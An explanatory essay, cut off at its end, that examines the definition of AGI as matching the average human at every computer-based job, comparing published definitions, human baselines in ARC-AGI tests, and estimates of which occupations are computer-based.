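# Defining AGI as matching the average human at every computer-based job: what the definition requires and where it is ambiguous

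## What the definition says and how it compares with others

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's, unlike a program that only plays chess. The term spread among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes this to frustration that projects like Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had drawn the field towards single tasks. Some researchers wanted a word for the older goal of a broadly capable machine. Since then, several companies have announced plans to build AGI, and some government policies mention it. Anyone applying such a policy or checking such a company's claim needs a way to tell whether a system counts as AGI.

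Under the common average-human definition, AGI is an AI system that does every computer-based job at least as well as the average human. This definition is attractive because it is about work, which people can inspect, and because it avoids the argument over what intelligence is. It also requires ordinary ability rather than genius. But two careful people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether the same system meets it.

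### The parts a judge has to fix

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The average-human definition has those three and two more: what "every" means and what "as well as" covers.

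The reference group is the set of people whose performance sets the bar, and "the average human" could refer to all adults, all computer users or the holders of the job in question. (A job holder is a person who has trained for a job and earns money doing it.) These groups can differ enormously in skill. For example, the average adult reads no Japanese, so almost any output would match or beat their attempt to translate a Japanese patent into English. The average patent translator would be much harder to match. In a test, the reference group's measured performance is called the human baseline, and the AI system is compared with it. If the testers recruited students but the definition refers to professionals, the baseline is the wrong one, however carefully they measured it.

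The definition covers computer-based jobs, meaning jobs whose duties a person can carry out through a computer and a network connection, without handling physical things. Bookkeeping qualifies, roofing doesn't, and many jobs fall somewhere in between. A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can judge, such as reconciling one month's accounts. A job is a set of tasks plus the duties that link them, such as noticing that March doesn't add up, remembering what the client said about it last year, and deciding whom to ring. Most tests of AI systems consist of tasks, so a judge who relies on them has to infer from the results whether a system can do whole jobs.

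Read literally, "every" means that a system is not AGI if it falls short of the average human at even one computer-based job. This matters more because AI systems tend to be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page, concludes that a machine at least as good as a human at each separate skill will in practice be much better than a human at many of them. A system that only just matches the average human at its worst job may therefore be far above human level at most of the others.

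"As well as" certainly covers quality, and it might also cover speed, cost, reliability and consistency. Reliability is the share of tasks a worker or system completes correctly, taking account of how bad the failures are. Consistency is how far repeated attempts at the same task give the same quality of result. Discussions of current systems also constantly refer to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For example, a system with a time horizon of four hours at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

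These dimensions can conflict. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that cuts hair very cheaply but slightly worse in some respects, and replaces every hairdresser. Unless such an AI counts as human-level, machines could replace all human workers without human-level AI ever having existed. But counting it requires deciding how much worse a haircut may be.

The result of the comparison also depends on the conditions set for the model and the person. A language model on its own only produces output, so software called a harness gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test or at work. The same model can pass a task in one harness and fail it in another. Similarly, the person may or may not have the internet, a colleague to ask, a week to prepare, or a reason to try hard.

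### The nearest published forms

The exact wording of the average-human definition has no identifiable author. The definition is one of several similar ones, which differ in ways that are easy to miss.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives an early definition of this kind. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, including conference participants and highly cited AI researchers, and 170 replied. They wanted a definition based on behaviour that avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence", which they thought elusive and likely to generate resistance. They defined "high-level machine intelligence", a term they coined, as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that they could not say what a typical human is, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded that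 person to answer anyway. They later wrote that it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. These differ because a few very common occupations could employ a large part of the workforce while making up a tiny share of all professions.

Their next question was how soon after such a machine there would be one that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. So the experts expected a gap between matching a typical human and far outdoing the best one.

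The best-known definition of this kind comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Many people learned of it from New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), which quoted him as saying that AGI is "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker" and gave the phrase "median human" as an example of his tone-deafness. He had used the phrase a year earlier in *AI for the Next Era*, a conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman that Greylock, Hoffman's venture-capital firm, recorded at a summit in August 2022. Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a machine-made summary of the video, places the definition in a chapter that begins about 27 minutes in.

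IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*, which traces the phrase to a different podcast, gives the fuller wording, including the part people usually leave out. In that wording, AGI could do anything you would be happy with a remote co-worker doing from behind a computer, including "learning how to go be a doctor" and learning to be "a very competent coder".

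That clause fits poorly with the median human, as the blogger Daniel Miessler noted in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means* in January 2023. He argued that a median person has an IQ of 100 and that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs a higher one. He put the bar for a competent co-worker in demanding knowledge work at about 120. That figure is his guess, and IQ is a crude measure of fitness for a job, but there is still a tension between setting the bar at the "median human" and including "learning how to go be a doctor", since most people never enter that profession.

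The two halves can be more or less reconciled by reading the definition as being about learning, so that a system must be able to pick up a job it does not yet know, as a good hire can. A summary of Greylock's video *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022) supports this reading, reporting that Altman treats the "meta-skill" of learning to figure things out as essential to AGI. A system that knows no medicine might then qualify if it could train as a doctor, while one that knows many medical facts might not if it could not learn a new hospital's procedures. This is a different test from giving a system a set of finished jobs and marking the results. Altman later became less attached to any sharp line, saying in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

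The 2025 forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* has the closest wording. It reserves "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer. Its two lower levels are "weak AGI", which reasons at human level but may lack things like long-term memory or perception, and "baby AGI", which solves novel problems at a level well within the human range, though possibly below its average. The post objects to the phrase "anything a human can do on a computer" because a system that can do anything any human can do, including Einstein, must be at least a genius, even though the phrase sounds like a description of ordinary ability.

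A commenter replied that the average person is a poor standard for any task that requires background knowledge. Most people around the world don't know the rules of chess, the commenter argued, but one would expect an AGI to play a passable game. The commenter proposed the median human after one month of training as the standard. The post's author partly agreed, but preferred "appropriate training" for both the human and the machine, because no system could know an organisation's classified procedures without being taught them.

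The post's wording also differs from the average-human definition in a way that changes which systems count as AGI. Under "everything the average person can do on a computer", the average person determines both the list of tasks and the standard of performance. Actuarial work is excluded because the average person can't do it. "Every computer-based job" includes actuarial work, so a judge has to decide whether to compare the system with an actuary or with someone who has no actuarial training.

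### Definitions outside the family

Other well-known definitions set the bar elsewhere, often because of what their writers were worried about. *AGI* is a short overview by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The earliest definition it cites is from Mark Gubrud, who was writing about nanotechnology and international security in 1997. His definition covers AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud thus compares AI systems with the human brain rather than the average person, and judges them by whether industry or the military could use them.

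OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Altman's later remark because the systems must outperform humans, not just match them, but looser because "most" leaves room for failures. The charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform. The same system could therefore qualify as AGI under the charter but not under Altman's working definition, or the reverse.

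The survey paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) redefined "high-level machine intelligence" to mean that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts lists the same definition for the 2016 and 2022 expert surveys, with instructions to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. This is a much higher bar than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the term means carrying out most professions as well as a typical human. Forecasts that use the same term can therefore refer to very different levels of ability.

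METR defines AGI as "AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", and includes complex projects lasting months. This covers nearly the same work as the average-human definition, but requires expert performance. METR also mentions definitions based on economic effects rather than ability, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. Those effects depend on customers, prices and regulation, so a very capable system could fail to meet these definitions for years.

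Survey results give a partial measure of how much wording affects forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They compare two milestones from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Framing the question differently for the same milestone could move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues attribute only part of the disagreement to definitions, because people with similar training, looking at the same data under the same definition, still reach very different conclusions about timing.

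### Why the definitions moved to the computer

Early descriptions of a generally intelligent machine included physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The later "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is the observation that what humans find easy is often difficult for machines, and the reverse. A computer can carry out complex mathematical operations, while most robots struggle to fold laundry or twist a doorknob. Mitchell told Scientific American that when it became clear this gap would last, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then what a human could do sitting at a computer with an internet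 connection.

The definition is limited to "computer-based" jobs largely because that is where machines had made progress. This is no reason to reject the limit, since work at a computer is a recognisable category that testers can examine without building a robot. But the limit makes the average-human definition easier to meet than Minsky's list, and passing would not show whether a system could do plumbing or nursing.

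### Side by side

| Definition | Reference group | Tasks | Quantifier | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-human definition | The average human, not further specified | Computer-based jobs | Every | Not stated |
| Altman, 2022 interview | A median human, hired as a co-worker | What a remote co-worker does at a computer, including learning a profession | Anything | Not stated |
| Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Human professions, with no exclusion of physical ones | Most | Not stated |
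| "Strong AGI" in *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* | The average person | What that person can do on a computer | Everything | Not stated |
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain | Industrial and military operations that need human intelligence | Essentially any phase | Speed equal to the brain's or better |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Humans, not further specified | Economically valuable work | Most | Not stated |
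| AI Impacts surveys | Human workers | All tasks, leaving aside any advantage of simply being human | Every | Cheaper than human workers |
| METR | Experts | Non-physical work, including projects that last months | The vast majority | Not stated |

The average-human definition can be harder to meet than METR's, which requires expert performance but allows exceptions. Suppose a system can carry a project through for months and works at expert level in 95 of every 100 computer-based jobs, but does worse than the average job holder in the other five, which include live captioning and some kinds of animation. This system is AGI by METR's wording, assuming those five jobs are a small part of all non-physical work. It isn't AGI by the average-human definition if "every" is taken literally and the reference group is the people who hold each job.

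Aguilera Briones ran a similar comparison on a claim people make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could meet definitions based on task performance, but it did not meet those based on levels of capability (such as Google DeepMind's), batteries of tests borrowed from human psychology, or measures of how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is better evidence about the definitions than about any system in use now.

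## Who the average human is

Suppose 100 random adults each prepare the annual accounts of the same small company, and an examiner marks their work out of 100. Ninety have never done bookkeeping and score 0. The other ten work as bookkeepers and average 80. What score would an AI system need to match the average human at this job?

Three ordinary uses of the word "average" set three different bars in this example. The median of the 100 scores is 0, so a system that returns a blank page meets it. The mean is 8, because the ten bookkeepers score 800 points in total and everyone else scores 0. A system might reach 8 by getting the company's name and a few totals right. If the average human is the average bookkeeper, the bar is 80 and the system has to do professional work.

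### Choosing the reference group

The most literal reading of "the average human" is the median of all adults. Most adults have never learned to do many computer-based jobs, such as actuarial work, patent translation and tax law, so the median performance at these jobs would be at or near zero, and a system could match it with almost no ability. The only real tests left would be jobs that most adults can do without training, such as typing up forms or answering routine emails.

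Limiting the group to computer users would suit a definition about computer work, but it hardly changes the result. Figures on the Luxembourg website lifelong-learning.lu put the share of adults who use the internet at 93%, up from 76% in 2012. If 93 of the 100 adults use computers, including all ten bookkeepers, the mean rises from 8 to 8.6 and the median stays at 0, because most people who can use a computer can't keep accounts on it.

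Comparing AI with the average person who holds each job sets a bar that an employer would recognise. The definition still needs to specify which job holders count, since a bookkeeper in her first month and one with twenty years' experience both hold the job, and standards differ between countries. But these choices change the bar much less than the choice between the average bookkeeper and the average person.

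The remaining option is ordinary people who have had some training. If a month's course brings the 90 untrained adults up to 30 points each, the bar is above trivial but below professional level.

| Reference group (invented numbers) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 adults | 0 | 8 |
| The 93 computer users | 0 | 8.6 |
| All 100 adults, after the 90 take a month's course | 30 | 35 |
| The 10 bookkeepers | 85 | 80 |

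The last row assumes that nine of the bookkeepers score 85 and the tenth scores 35. A system that scores 82 then beats the mean of 80 but not the median of 85. The median has a practical advantage because it only requires ranking people. Graders who compare two sets of accounts and pick the better one produce a ranking without scores, which isn't enough to calculate a mean. A mean also requires a scale on which going from 0 to 10 is worth as much as going from 80 to 90, and few jobs have such a scale.

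### One average person, or an average for each task

The phrase "average human" also leaves open whether to take the average separately for each task or to look for one average person. Suppose three people do three tasks, again with invented scores. Ann scores 90 at writing, 50 at arithmetic and 10 at coding. Ben scores 10, 90 and 50 on the same tasks, and Carol scores 50, 10 and 90. The median is 50 on every task, but each person scores below 50 on one of them. If the average is taken separately for each task, a system that scores 50 on all three matches the average human at everything, although none of these people does.

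The alternative is to compare the system with one average person at every job. Altman's median human whom you could hire as a co-worker sounds like this. But one person has one job, or perhaps two, and would do badly at nearly all the others, so the bar for most jobs would again be close to zero. The definition therefore makes much more sense with a separate average for each job, even though one system then has to match many specialists.

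### What the average adult can do

The accounts example assumes a specialised job. The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) provides evidence on more general problem solving. It is run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and tests people aged 16 to 65. Thirty-one countries and economies took part in the latest round, in 2023, according to the OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*. One of the survey's tests covers "adaptive problem solving", which means working out what a problem is, finding the relevant information and carrying out a solution across different kinds of information environment. The test is a reasonable guide to how people cope with unfamiliar problems on a screen, though it doesn't measure performance in any particular job.

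The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports an average adaptive problem-solving score of 251 on a scale from 0 to 500, with a standard deviation of 47. On average, 29% of adults were at the two lowest of the five levels. People with low scores struggle with problems that have several steps or require watching several variables, according to a description quoted by the Israeli website Madan. Only 5% reached the top level, where people can adapt to an unexpected change even if they have to rethink the whole problem.

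A lot of office work has several steps and changes halfway through. If the bar is the average adult, a system could meet it while doing such work rather poorly by professional standards.

Average scores in the survey also vary widely by country. Finland and Japan averaged 276 and Chile 218, a 58-point gap, larger than the standard deviation for individuals. People aged 25 to 34 did best and those aged 55 to 65 did worst. Adults with at least one university-educated parent scored 42 points higher than those whose parents hadn't finished upper secondary school. Since most of the participating countries are fairly rich, the average adult in the world would probably score below 251. The OECD's *Insights and Interpretations* (2024) notes that the problem-solving results are not comparable with those of the survey's first round, so it is unclear whether the average is rising.

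### DeepMind's percentiles

A well-known attempt to fix the reference group came from researchers at Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, looked at nine existing definitions of AGI, including an early one by Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel about doing the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. They objected that it left open "which people?", even though Legg was one of the paper's own authors. Their replacement is a ladder of levels:

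| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. From Level 2 up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

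In the accounts example, a blank page matches the median adult and is at Level 1 at best, while work that matches the median bookkeeper is at Level 2. The two main readings of "the average human" therefore fall on different levels, so a judge can say which one they mean. Morris and colleagues think Level 2, "Competent AGI", is closest to what most earlier definitions meant.

The weak point is the word "skilled". Suppose 20 of the 90 untrained adults take an evening class and can then produce accounts worth 20 points. If they count as skilled, the skilled group has 30 members and a median of 20. If they don't, the median is 85. The seemingly precise percentile therefore depends heavily on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues seem to break their own rule when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Under that rule,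 they should have compared it with people who can draw.

They also leave open whether the human may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace. The same reasoning creates a problem for office jobs. If bookkeepers already give half their work to a language model, including that help in the baseline requires the system to match a person plus a system much like itself, while excluding it may describe a way of working that most bookkeepers have given up. A judge therefore has to specify which tools the humans may use and the year of the comparison, as well as the group of humans.

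### Giving the average person some training

In the forum discussion under *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, commenters suggested fixing the definition by keeping the median human but training them first, for a month or with "appropriate training".

A month works quite well for jobs that people can learn in that time. Most adults could probably become passable at answering customers' questions by chat or entering invoices, and it is reasonable to require an AI system to do as well.

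The one-month rule has the odd effect of setting a lower bar for jobs that are harder to learn. Part of a doctor's work, such as remote consultations and interpreting test results, happens at a computer. After a month of training, the median person would know some terminology and recognise a few common conditions, but would be useless as a doctor. The bar for medicine would therefore be close to zero, and a system could clear it while being dangerous to consult.

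A judge could exclude the jobs that the median person can't learn in a month. The definition would then leave out medicine, law, actuarial work and much of programming, so it would no longer cover every computer-based job.

"Appropriate training" avoids this by giving the median person as long as the job needs, which for a doctor is many years, but not everyone would finish. Suppose 100 random adults start medical school and 30 qualify (again an invented number). If the 70 who drop out count as zeros, the median is still zero. If only the 30 who qualify count, the reference group is very nearly the group of job holders. The median that includes dropouts also can't be measured, because medical schools don't admit random adults, whereas testers can recruit working doctors.

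For jobs like these, the sensible reference group is therefore the people who do the job. This makes the definition stricter than "average human" suggests, because job holders chose their profession and got through its selection process, and many who were bad at it have left. The average doctor, for example, is probably better at medicine than the average person would be after the same education.

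The forum poster would probably dislike this, since their point was that a definition of general intelligence should include most people. One commenter replied that most of the interesting things humanity does are done by people with abilities most humans lack, so a definition that most humans meet misses what matters. The poster answered that such abilities belong to superintelligence, a separate category. Both positions are coherent, but the word "job" favours the stricter one, because an employer who needs a bookkeeper hires someone who can keep books rather than the median adult.

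Part of the training proposal is still worth keeping. A new bookkeeper gets a handover because they don't know the client's filing system, so a fair test would give the same handover to both the AI system and the job holder.

### What happened to the human baseline in ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, largely avoid the training problem because they need no specialist knowledge. For the two most recent versions, the foundation recruited members of the public and compared AI systems with them. The meaning of "human level" should be at least as clear for these tests as for any other.

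Each task in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. More than 400 people tried the tasks, about nine or ten per task, and ARC Prize required that at least two of them solve each task within two attempts. On this basis, ARC Prize listed humans at 100% on its leaderboard.

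The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that this was misleading. ARC Prize's web page gave average human performance as 60%. The post also estimates the average for the 120 "semi-private" tasks, on which the leaderboard ranks AI systems. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, which puts the average score at 53% or lower. The author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on that set.

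The 100% is a result for the group as a whole. A couple of people could do each task, but they were different people for different tasks. This is the same problem as in the Ann, Ben and Carol example, except that the bar is near the best performance on each task rather than the middle one.

Two successes are also weak evidence that a task is easy for people in general. If only 10% of people can solve a task and ten try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will succeed, so some tasks that 90% of people would fail could be included.

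Before the test came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* predicted that a smart human would score over 95% with no training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 95.0%, which is below the listed human score, far above the average human score, and about level with the prediction for a smart human.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games whose rules and goals players have to discover by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests with 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who played each game once, without having seen it before. As before, at least two people had to be able to finish each game.

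The score depends on how many actions the AI system takes compared with a human baseline. For each level of a game that the system completes:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI system takes 10, it scores 100% for that level. If it takes 20, it scores 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the last one is worth five fifteenths of the total. A system that completes only the first four can get at most 66.7%, however efficient it is. The overall score is the average across games.

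The score therefore depends on whose actions form the baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026 the foundation changed it to the median player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the main reason, because on at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest route, so one lucky player could set a baseline that skill alone wouldn't reach. The foundation also raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slightly poor level wouldn't spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game.

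ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI systems. The best models were scoring below 1% at the time, so their published results changed even less. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, moving from third place to first, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 0.37% to 0.40% and dropped to second. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline can't lower a score, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the runs that ARC Prize counted.

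The new baseline is the median of the players who completed the level, not everyone who tried it. If the number of finishers is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. If all ten players finish a level, the baseline moves from second place to sixth. If only two finish, it stays at second place, so on the levels that people find hardest, the "median player" can still be one of the best two out of ten.

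This leaves out many players. ARC Prize published the results for the 25 public games, which it intended to be easier than the private ones. Added together, these results cover 342 plays, of which 145, or 42%, ended with the player finishing the game. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median result among all players was a failure, just as the median adult produced no accounts.

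Some of these failures probably reflect effort more than ability. Players had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they finished, which gave them a reason to give up quickly on hard games. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although testers didn't ask people to stop until 20 minutes had passed.

Defining humans as 100% doesn't show how many of them never finish, as a forum user called momom2 rightly noted. momom2 also called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. That goes too far, since ARC Prize states its rules and has released the public games' data.

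Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied with the harness used to test it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two scores on the semi-private games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In a separate Adapter run at a higher effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

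Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this mixes the two harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage did the same. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

There is a case for using the Adapter when comparing Astra with people, though, because it gives Astra something similar to a human player's memory of what they were thinking two moves ago. With the Adapter, Astra matches or beats the median finisher, but under the Standard harness it doesn't. It is hard to tell whether 62.7% would beat the average person who tried the games, because the 42% counts only complete wins, while the score gives partial credit on harder games.

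ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games aren't jobs, and they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But they are useful for judging the average-human definition because they show that, even without the problem of specialist knowledge, there is no single human score to match.

### Is "human level" a meaningful standard at all?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human" is ill-defined as a standard of comparison because people differ in culture, education, personal history and access to tools. Nobody has agreed on how to combine their abilities into one score or on what resources they may use. Majumdar adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, because they fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. Majumdar therefore considers "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison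 that cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

The forum post *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* recommends avoiding the term for similar reasons. The comments lend this recommendation some support. One person had always understood the term to mean the median or perhaps the mean human, while another took it to cover anything from the 10th to the 100th percentile. The post's author also asked why the middle should matter more than an IQ of 95, 107 or 126, since becoming smarter than half of humanity doesn't suddenly increase risk.

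Majumdar's objection is correct about the phrase on its own, but his paper suggests the answer. He argues that a claim about AGI becomes meaningful once it specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to measure performance and what resources are available. A judge can specify the human side in the same way. For example, somebody could test the claim that "this system prepares small-company accounts at least as well as the median bookkeeper employed in Britain in 2026, using the same software and after the same two-week handover". This is a sociological comparison, as a driving test is, and that is enough for a practical definition. Humans aren't general in the formal sense, but that doesn't matter here because the definition covers only jobs that people do.

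Stating the group and its training makes the 50th percentile measurable, but doesn't explain why it should be the threshold. A system at the 45th percentile of bookkeepers would fail and one at the 55th would pass, although their clients might not notice the difference.

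## Which jobs and tasks count as computer-based

To meet the average-human definition, a system must match the average worker in every computer-based job, such as bookkeeping or patent translation. Checking this requires a list of those jobs. The usual starting point is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It groups more than 55,000 job titles into 1,016 occupations and has detailed data for 923 of those occupations.

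O*NET's *Task Statements*, the file that describes what people do in each occupation, has 18,838 entries, about 20 per occupation. Each entry belongs to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if at least 67% of the workers surveyed say it is relevant to their job and its average importance rating is at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. All other tasks are "supplemental". A judge could use this distinction to ignore duties that few people in an occupation have.

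The database doesn't record which occupations people can do at a computer. Researchers have had to work that out themselves, and their answers differ a lot.

### Estimates of how much work is remote

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used the database to estimate how many Americans could work from home. According to *consequences of automating remote work*, an analysis from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, they looked for survey answers that suggested people couldn't do an occupation at home, such as most workers being outdoors every day or the average worker dealing with violent people at least once a week. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs tend to pay more, so they accounted for about 46% of wages.

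For its own estimate, Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in the database as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. The model labeled about 34% of tasks remote. But only 18% of occupations had remote labels on all of their three most important tasks, and only 13% on all of their top five, so by these labels at most 13% of occupations are wholly remote.

Epoch AI suggests that the 13% is so much lower than Dingel and Neiman's 37% because the pandemic changed people's standards. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do from home during an emergency, when doctors were seeing patients by video, perhaps with some loss of quality. Part of the gap may also come from the counting. The 37% is a share of jobs, so larger occupations count for more, while the 13% counts each occupation once. Dingel and Neiman also include an occupation unless a survey answer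 rules it out, whereas the 13% excludes any occupation with a physical task among its top five.

Even fewer jobs actually allow people to work from home. *What Makes Work from Home Work?* (Nestoriak and Oh, 2025) uses a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers from 2018 to 2022, in which only 11.4% of workers had jobs that allowed regular telework. Even in the occupations with the most telework, only about two thirds of jobs allowed it. Permission is a poor guide to whether a job is computer-based, because two software developers with the same skills can have employers with different policies. But the survey does show how much jobs with the same title can differ.

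"Remote" and "computer-based" also mean different things. A seamstress who sews at home works remotely, but not at a computer. An intelligence analyst may do all her work at a computer but have to do it on site because she can't take files out of the building. Remote-work figures are therefore only a rough guide to how many jobs are computer-based.

The list of computer-based jobs also changes over time, so a judge should put a date on it. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021), the share of US workers in occupations that don't require physical presence rose from 35% to 42% between 2003 and February 2020. Over the same period, the share in occupations that make heavy use of email, phone and memos rose from under 10% to almost 50%. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 600 million job adverts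 and found that the share offering at least one remote day a week more than tripled in the US between 2019 and 2026.

### Whole jobs, or the computer-based part of any job

"Computer-based jobs" could mean only jobs that people can do entirely at a computer, such as bookkeeping, or it could also include the computer-based parts of all other jobs, such as writing quotes as a roofer or keeping records as a nurse.

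Two studies started from the same database but kept very different numbers of tasks because they used different rules. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) kept tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar filter but exempted 427 occupations by hand, because the filter sometimes dropped occupations widely thought to be exposed to AI, such as nursing and teaching. This left 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations.

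That is about 20 tasks per occupation, the same as in the unfiltered database, while Shao and colleagues' list has about seven. The exempted occupations therefore seem to have kept nearly all their tasks, probably including physical ones. This may suit a study of how AI affects nurses, but using the list to test for AGI would require a system with no body to do bedside care.

The argument for a wide list is that people in mainly physical jobs also do a lot of computer work. A system that could do a bookkeeper's invoices but not a plumber's would have an odd gap in its abilities. But the computer-based part of a job often depends on the rest. A nurse can type a note that a patient looks worse than yesterday in a minute, but only after seeing the patient on both days. To test a system on writing that note, somebody has to supply what the nurse saw, and choosing what to supply is much of the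 skill. There is also no worker to compare the system with, because nobody's job is to write such notes about patients they have never met.

The word "job" in the definition supports the narrow list. But if one physical duty is enough to exclude a job, the list becomes unreasonably short, because it would leave out even an accountant who collects a box of receipts from a client once a year.

One way to relax the rule is to set a threshold. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test of AI systems on professional work, counts an occupation as digital if more than 60% of its tasks are, weighted by how much they matter. But the remaining tasks may be the job's main purpose. If a surgeon spends most of the week on notes, email and scheduling, surgery could pass as a digital occupation. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think-tank, similarly points out that two occupations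 with the same average exposure to AI can be quite different, because the exposure may be spread across all the tasks in one and concentrated in a few in the other.

A better rule comes from the employer survey that Nestoriak and Oh used, which asks whether workers can regularly perform their "critical job function" away from the workplace. The survey defines this function as the job's main purpose and the main thing the pay is for. This rule includes accountancy, even if accountants sometimes handle paper receipts, and excludes surgery, even though surgeons use email. A judge can then leave out the accountant's occasional physical duties and test everything else.

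### Doing the tasks and holding the job

A system that can do all 20 or so tasks listed for an occupation may still be unable to hold the job, because someone has to put each task into a form the system can start on.

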